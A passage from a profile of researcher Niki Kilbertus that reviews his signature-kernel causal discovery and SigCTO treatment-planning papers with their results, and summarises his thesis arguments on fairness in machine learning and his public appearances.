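The idea is to look for missing dependence. If A affects C only through B, then A carries no further information about C once B is known, so there should be no arrow from A to C. Time helps orient the remaining arrows, because the past can influence the future but not the reverse.

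Ordinary statistical tests compare single numbers, but each recording is a whole curve, perhaps measured at irregular times. Manten and colleagues therefore use the "signature" of a curve, a long list of summaries that describe how far each variable moved and in what order. If X rises before Y in one recording and after Y in another, the total changes may be the same but the signatures differ. A formula called the signature kernel measures how similar two curves' signatures are. To test whether A and C are related once B is known, the method swaps the curves of one variable between recordings in which B behaved similarly. If the dependence in the real data is no stronger than in the swapped data, the method removes the arrow between A and C.

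Manten and colleagues proved that their procedure finds the correct graph if the test makes no errors, the graph has no feedback loops between variables, and no influences cancel exactly. They also proved that the test's errors vanish as the number of recordings grows. Excluding feedback loops is a serious restriction, since they are common in biology and climate. It is also hard to avoid, because a further proof shows that no method based on this kind of independence test can recover every graph with loops.

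The main competing method in the simulations was SCOTCH, which fits a neural network to the process. The table gives the average number of wrong arrows per graph, with 200 recordings of each system. The signature method's figures are for the better of its two versions.

| Variables | Signature method | SCOTCH, best setting | SCOTCH, worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 13.7 |
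| 10 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 64.3 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 15.3 |
| 50 | 45.9 | 5.4 | 102.8 |

Manten and colleagues argue that nobody could pick the best SCOTCH setting without already knowing the graph. That is a fair point about real data, but the same setting was best at both 20 and 50 variables, so the signature method seems weaker on large systems. SCOTCH's best setting also performed best when one variable affected only the size of another's random fluctuations.

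The signature method has a clearer advantage when there are hidden confounders. In one example with an unrecorded common cause, it drew a false link in 8 of 100 runs, compared with 88 for SCOTCH. The paper's test on real data used share prices. The true causal graph was unknown, so the test measured trading profits instead. Trades based on the method returned 7.6%, more than those based on its rivals, but a profitable trade does not show that one share price causes another to move.

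### Choosing treatments from past records

A bank can learn about rejected applicants by approving a few at random, as the fairness research showed, but a hospital usually cannot try untested dosing schedules on patients and has to learn from past treatment. It could fit a model to old records and search for the plan with the best predicted outcome, but the search may favour unusual plans for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

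SigCTO, a method that Schneider, Manten and Kilbertus (2026) proposed in *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization*, penalises such plans. It gives each plan a score, and lower is better:

score = predicted cost + λ × estimated prediction error

"Cost" here combines the patient's condition with the burden of treatment. The signature kernel is used to estimate the prediction error by comparing predicted courses of illness with recorded ones, and λ sets the degree of caution. Schneider and colleagues proved that if λ is large enough, the score computed with the exact prediction error is never below the plan's true cost, so a plan with a low score would also have a low true cost. The proof assumes, among other things, that the records contain every relevant variable. In practice nobody knows how large λ has to be, and the error is only estimated, so the guarantee does not fully carry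 over to real use.

The main tests used simulators of lung cancer and Covid-19 that can calculate the true result of any plan. With λ = 100, the true cost of SigCTO's plans on two cancer tasks averaged 7% and 19% of the cost without a penalty. A rival penalty based on the model's own uncertainty reduced the cost only to 39% and 66%. On the Covid-19 task, with λ = 1,000, SigCTO's plans averaged 52% of the unpenalised cost, though results varied widely between the 15 simulated starting situations.

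SigCTO also found lower-cost plans than two existing methods for predicting treatment effects, but this comparison is less informative because the existing methods chose from a list of 100 plans, while SigCTO could search freely. When SigCTO had to choose from the same list without its penalty, it did about as well as they did. Its advantage seems to come from the wider search and the penalty rather than from better predictions.

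Schneider and colleagues also used 10,826 records of intensive-care patients with septic shock. Nobody can know how these patients would have fared under a new plan, so the researchers could only check parts of the method. Its predicted costs had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the recorded ones, barely above the 0.66 of the better existing method. The estimated error had a correlation of only 0.26 with the actual error, so the penalty is a weak warning signal on real patients. In further simulations, the method could make plans worse when important variables were missing or when hidden factors strongly influenced who got which treatment, both of which are common in hospital records. The method's caution may also keep doctors close to past practice when a very different plan would be better.

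### DYNAMICAUS and the Munich collaborators

DYNAMICAUS, Kilbertus's Starting Grant project, partly funded the treatment research. Starting Grants normally provide up to 1.5 million euros over five years. The project studies cause and effect in dynamical systems, combining the two main strands of his work. Its three test areas are climate, treatment planning and epidemics. The project also includes an ethicist, which connects it to his earlier work on fairness.

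His collaborators Veronika Eyring and Stefan Feuerriegel work in two of these areas, climate and treatment. Kilbertus also co-supervises doctoral research with Mihaela van der Schaar, a Cambridge professor who works on machine learning for medicine. He co-wrote papers with Fabian Theis in 2021 and 2022 on neural networks that model change over time, including how to keep such models sparse.

The two identifiability papers and the treatment paper acknowledge the same grant from the federal research ministry. That grant probably funds CausalNet, the project Kilbertus helps lead with Stefan Bauer.

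## Public statements on fairness and AI in society

Most of Kilbertus's public statements about AI and society concern fairness and date from his doctorate. The fullest is in his thesis, which opens with a long discussion of justice and social context. He tells readers they may skip this discussion if they only want the methods.

### The 2017 interview

Kilbertus explained his first fairness paper to a general audience in *The Question is Why*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems dated 19 December 2017. He said that nobody asked whether a computer was fair when learning machines were used only in industry, but that now that the same algorithms make decisions about people, one has to ask whether they discriminate, intentionally or not.

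He gave the example of a bank whose algorithm finds that borrowers in one postcode area default more often than those elsewhere. The bank may then refuse everyone who lives there, to be safe. Suppose that 15% of borrowers in the area default, compared with 5% elsewhere. Refusing 1,000 applicants from the area would turn away 850 people who would have repaid. If many members of a minority live there, the rule also puts that minority at a disadvantage, even though the bank never asks about ethnicity.

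Kilbertus wanted developers to find out why defaults are more common in such an area, and more generally to ask how their data came about. The same default rate could result from a large local employer closing, or from lenders having long charged residents higher interest, which makes loans harder to repay. In the second case, the bank would be penalising people for earlier unequal treatment. Kilbertus did not explain in the interview what the bank should do once it knew the reason.

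"At this point it is all theory," Kilbertus said of the research. He and his co-authors had done no experiments, he said, and no company in the world used a fair algorithm of the kind they envisaged. He attributed this to the causal reasoning, which would take time and money. By 2019 he had tested counterfactual fairness on real data, so his remark about experiments no longer held. What he said about companies may have stayed true for longer, since his later fairness papers also rely on archived or simulated data.

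The institute opens its press release with a bolder claim, that society will accept AI only if it applies fairness the way humans do. This fits awkwardly with the concession later in the release that no definition of fairness suits every culture.

### Why the thesis does not define fairness

By 2020 Kilbertus was putting more weight on the setting in which algorithms operate. In the abstract for *Fairness in machine learning*, a talk on 16 March 2020 at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, he listed long-term consequences among the concerns about automated decisions, along with fairness and privacy. He planned to end with "socioalgorithmic systems", meaning algorithms together with the data collection that feeds them and the social effects of their decisions.

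In his thesis, which develops this view, Kilbertus declines to define fairness objectively or even to offer an opinion on what is fair. He calls formal criteria, including the causal ones he helped invent, "mere candidates" that may capture part of what some people consider fair in a given context. He admits that his wording will not always be this careful and asks readers to remember the caveat.

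One of his reasons is that people disagree about what is fair. He cites a 1984 study by Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel, who found no consensus on how to divide goods fairly and doubted that any sweeping theory could settle the question. Moral views also change over time, and Kilbertus guesses that earlier societies were about as sure of their values as we are of ours, and that later generations may "despair over our current moral wrongdoing".

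Kilbertus also points out that a fairness criterion that suits one setting may be wrong for another. He borrows three examples from Reuben Binns, who has written on what political philosophy can offer machine learning. In elections, everyone gets one vote regardless of skill or effort. In hiring, most people accept that skill and effort should count, though they may disagree about what to do if past discrimination has affected who acquired the skills. At airport security, some people would want searches shared equally among groups even if the data showed that some groups posed a higher risk.

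Even within one setting, it may be unclear how much a decision-maker should correct. Kilbertus imagines a warehouse owner who hires only people able to lift 40 pounds (about 18 kg), a requirement that fewer women and older people will meet. The owner could treat this as a fact about the job or offer free strength training, and Kilbertus leaves open in the thesis which is right. The time horizon also matters. Kilbertus cites a 2018 analysis by Lydia Liu and others, who found that enforcing common fairness criteria can harm the group they are meant to help. For instance, a loan that a borrower cannot repay damages the borrower's credit score.

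Kilbertus proposes that researchers spend less time looking for the right fairness criterion and more time deciding what they are willing to assume about how the data arose. This makes some disagreements easier to handle, because people can look for evidence about whether one quantity influences another. Moral disagreements remain, such as whether department choice excuses the admissions gap at Berkeley.

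The thesis also cites Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to treating sex as a cause, which Kilbertus does not try to refute, though his own criteria are open to it. He expects the debate to become crucial for measuring discrimination in general, not only in machine learning.

### Data as a product of choices

In his thesis, Kilbertus expands on the advice from the 2017 interview to ask how data came about. He complains that machine learning engineers often seem to think their job starts once the data are ready. By then, someone has already chosen what to measure and on what scale, and no calibrated instrument exists for social categories such as race or gender.

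Even data about roads can reflect social differences. Boston used a smartphone app that detected potholes through the phone's sensors and reported them automatically. Fewer people in poorer areas and areas with many elderly residents had smartphones, so the app recorded fewer potholes there. Repair crews relying on its data would have neglected those streets.

He also criticises a standard method in his own field, which is to train a model to be as accurate as possible subject to a fairness constraint. Researchers add the constraint because they suspect past discrimination has distorted the recorded outcomes, but they measure accuracy against those same outcomes.

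For example, suppose that 20 of the 100 people in each of two groups commit a new offence, and that the police arrest all 20 in one group but only 10 in the other. Measured against the arrest records, a model that flags only the 30 people arrested is 100% accurate, while a model that flags all 40 offenders is 95% accurate because 10 of them were not arrested. The second model treats the groups equally and is right about everyone, but its fairness appears to reduce accuracy when the records are used to measure it.

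The criticism applies to some of Kilbertus's own work. *Blind Justice*, his paper on encrypted data, trains models in this way and reports their accuracy against recorded outcomes. He does not claim to have a solution and writes that there is no widely accepted way to build such moral judgements about data into an algorithm.

Decisions also change the data that come later. A traffic forecast can lead drivers to take the roads it shows as clear, which then become congested. Kilbertus contrasts this with the natural sciences, where the laws of physics do not react to what researchers do.

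He concludes that researchers have to get used to making assumptions they may be unable to test, and to stating them openly. He hopes the discomfort will drive them to consult experts on the subject. This hope may be optimistic for companies, because a lender under suspicion could choose a causal graph that makes it look fair. Sensitivity checks like those in his 2019 paper offer some protection. In the thesis, he lists wrong arrows in the causal graph as a problem for future work, and his Munich group took it up in 2025.

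### What algorithms can and cannot do about injustice

Kilbertus argues that a badly specified automated system can often do far more harm than any single human decision-maker, because one system can handle so many cases. A prejudiced loan officer affects only the customers they serve, while a faulty model may affect every applicant to the bank.

The thesis supports this with examples rather than measurements. Amazon's free same-day delivery left out postcodes with mostly black residents in some American cities, and its face recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Kilbertus cautions that in many of his cases outsiders did not know how the system worked or whether it used machine learning. He also includes a case without an algorithm, a randomised study in India in which teachers gave lower marks to exams that seemed to come from lower-caste children.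 The examples show that this sort of harm happens, but not how often automated systems do worse than the people they replace.

Kilbertus's strongest doubts about technical solutions concern bail. American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence before trial, and judges may detain those with high scores. Machine learning has a lot to offer if one accepts that prediction is the task, but people also miss court because they have no childcare or transport, cannot afford to lose a day's work, or have another hearing at the same time. For them, Kilbertus suggests, providing childcare, transport and a way to contact the court may be more useful than improving the score. He notes that a 2019 lawsuit settlement in Harris County, Texas, included some of these measures.

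The argument is strong for missed hearings but weaker for new offences, which a lift to the courthouse would not prevent. It also raises a difficulty for the thesis, whose experiment on the COMPAS data compares rules for deciding who goes free without considering whether some other kind of help would work better. Kilbertus accepts that the technical chapters need strict simplifying assumptions, but justifies them by arguing that algorithms can be at fault even within a flawed larger system.

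Discussing the use of chance in that experiment, Kilbertus writes that deciding every release by coin toss would be unethical, and he calls for research on how to explore ethically. He points out that a lender or court could learn without randomness by following a fixed scheme, such as approving every tenth case, though a defendant kept in jail for being ninth in line would probably not consider that fairer than a coin toss.

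He is also uneasy about who builds these systems. He writes that democracies have ways to stop individual policy makers from putting their private opinions into law, but that nothing comparable exists for engineers, software developers and data collectors. These professions do not reflect the make-up of society, so their members may fail to anticipate harms to people unlike themselves. Kilbertus thinks diversity and inclusion may matter more for fair systems than the algorithms do, though he leaves a proper discussion to others.

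Kilbertus calls this perspective "rather pessimistic", but he still sees value in technical work. Companies were still deploying large systems without considering fairness at any stage, so even imperfect methods could do a lot of good. Statistical tools can also expose existing discrimination, including discrimination by people, and provide the evidence needed to force a change.

In the more personal "Final remarks" of his thesis, Kilbertus hopes that his methods help to make a narrow and unrealistic theory more realistic, "perhaps even to the point" where using it does more good than harm. This modest hope implies that he did not think the field had clearly reached that point. He then switches from "we" to "I" and appeals to readers to listen to people who suffer discrimination and give them agency. The thesis ends with the sentence "Smarter algorithms are no substitute for empathy, mutual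 respect, and activism."

### Public appearances in 2025

By 2025, publicity about Kilbertus focused on science. MCML's text accompanying its August film describes his aim as building algorithms that help researchers uncover cause and effect in fields such as biology, chemistry and healthcare. It does not mention fairness or quote him directly.

He still took part in public discussions about AI and society that autumn. At the opening of the Leopoldina's annual assembly in Halle on 25 September, he joined a panel on how to make AI serve people. The other speakers were the AI researcher Nadja Klein, the computer scientist Cordelia Schmid and the innovation researcher Dietmar Harhoff, and the journalist Christoph Drösser moderated, according to the Leopoldina's *Artificial intelligence in society and research* (2025).

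Six days later, an online lunchtime event addressed trust in generative AI and was billed as a dialogue between science and politics. Die Junge Akademie's *Leopoldina Lunchtalk* (2025) lists Kilbertus as a participant. Both sources are event notices, so they show which subjects he was willing to discuss in public but not his views on them.

Kilbertus does not appear to have taken a public position on risks from advanced AI, on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on specific AI regulation.
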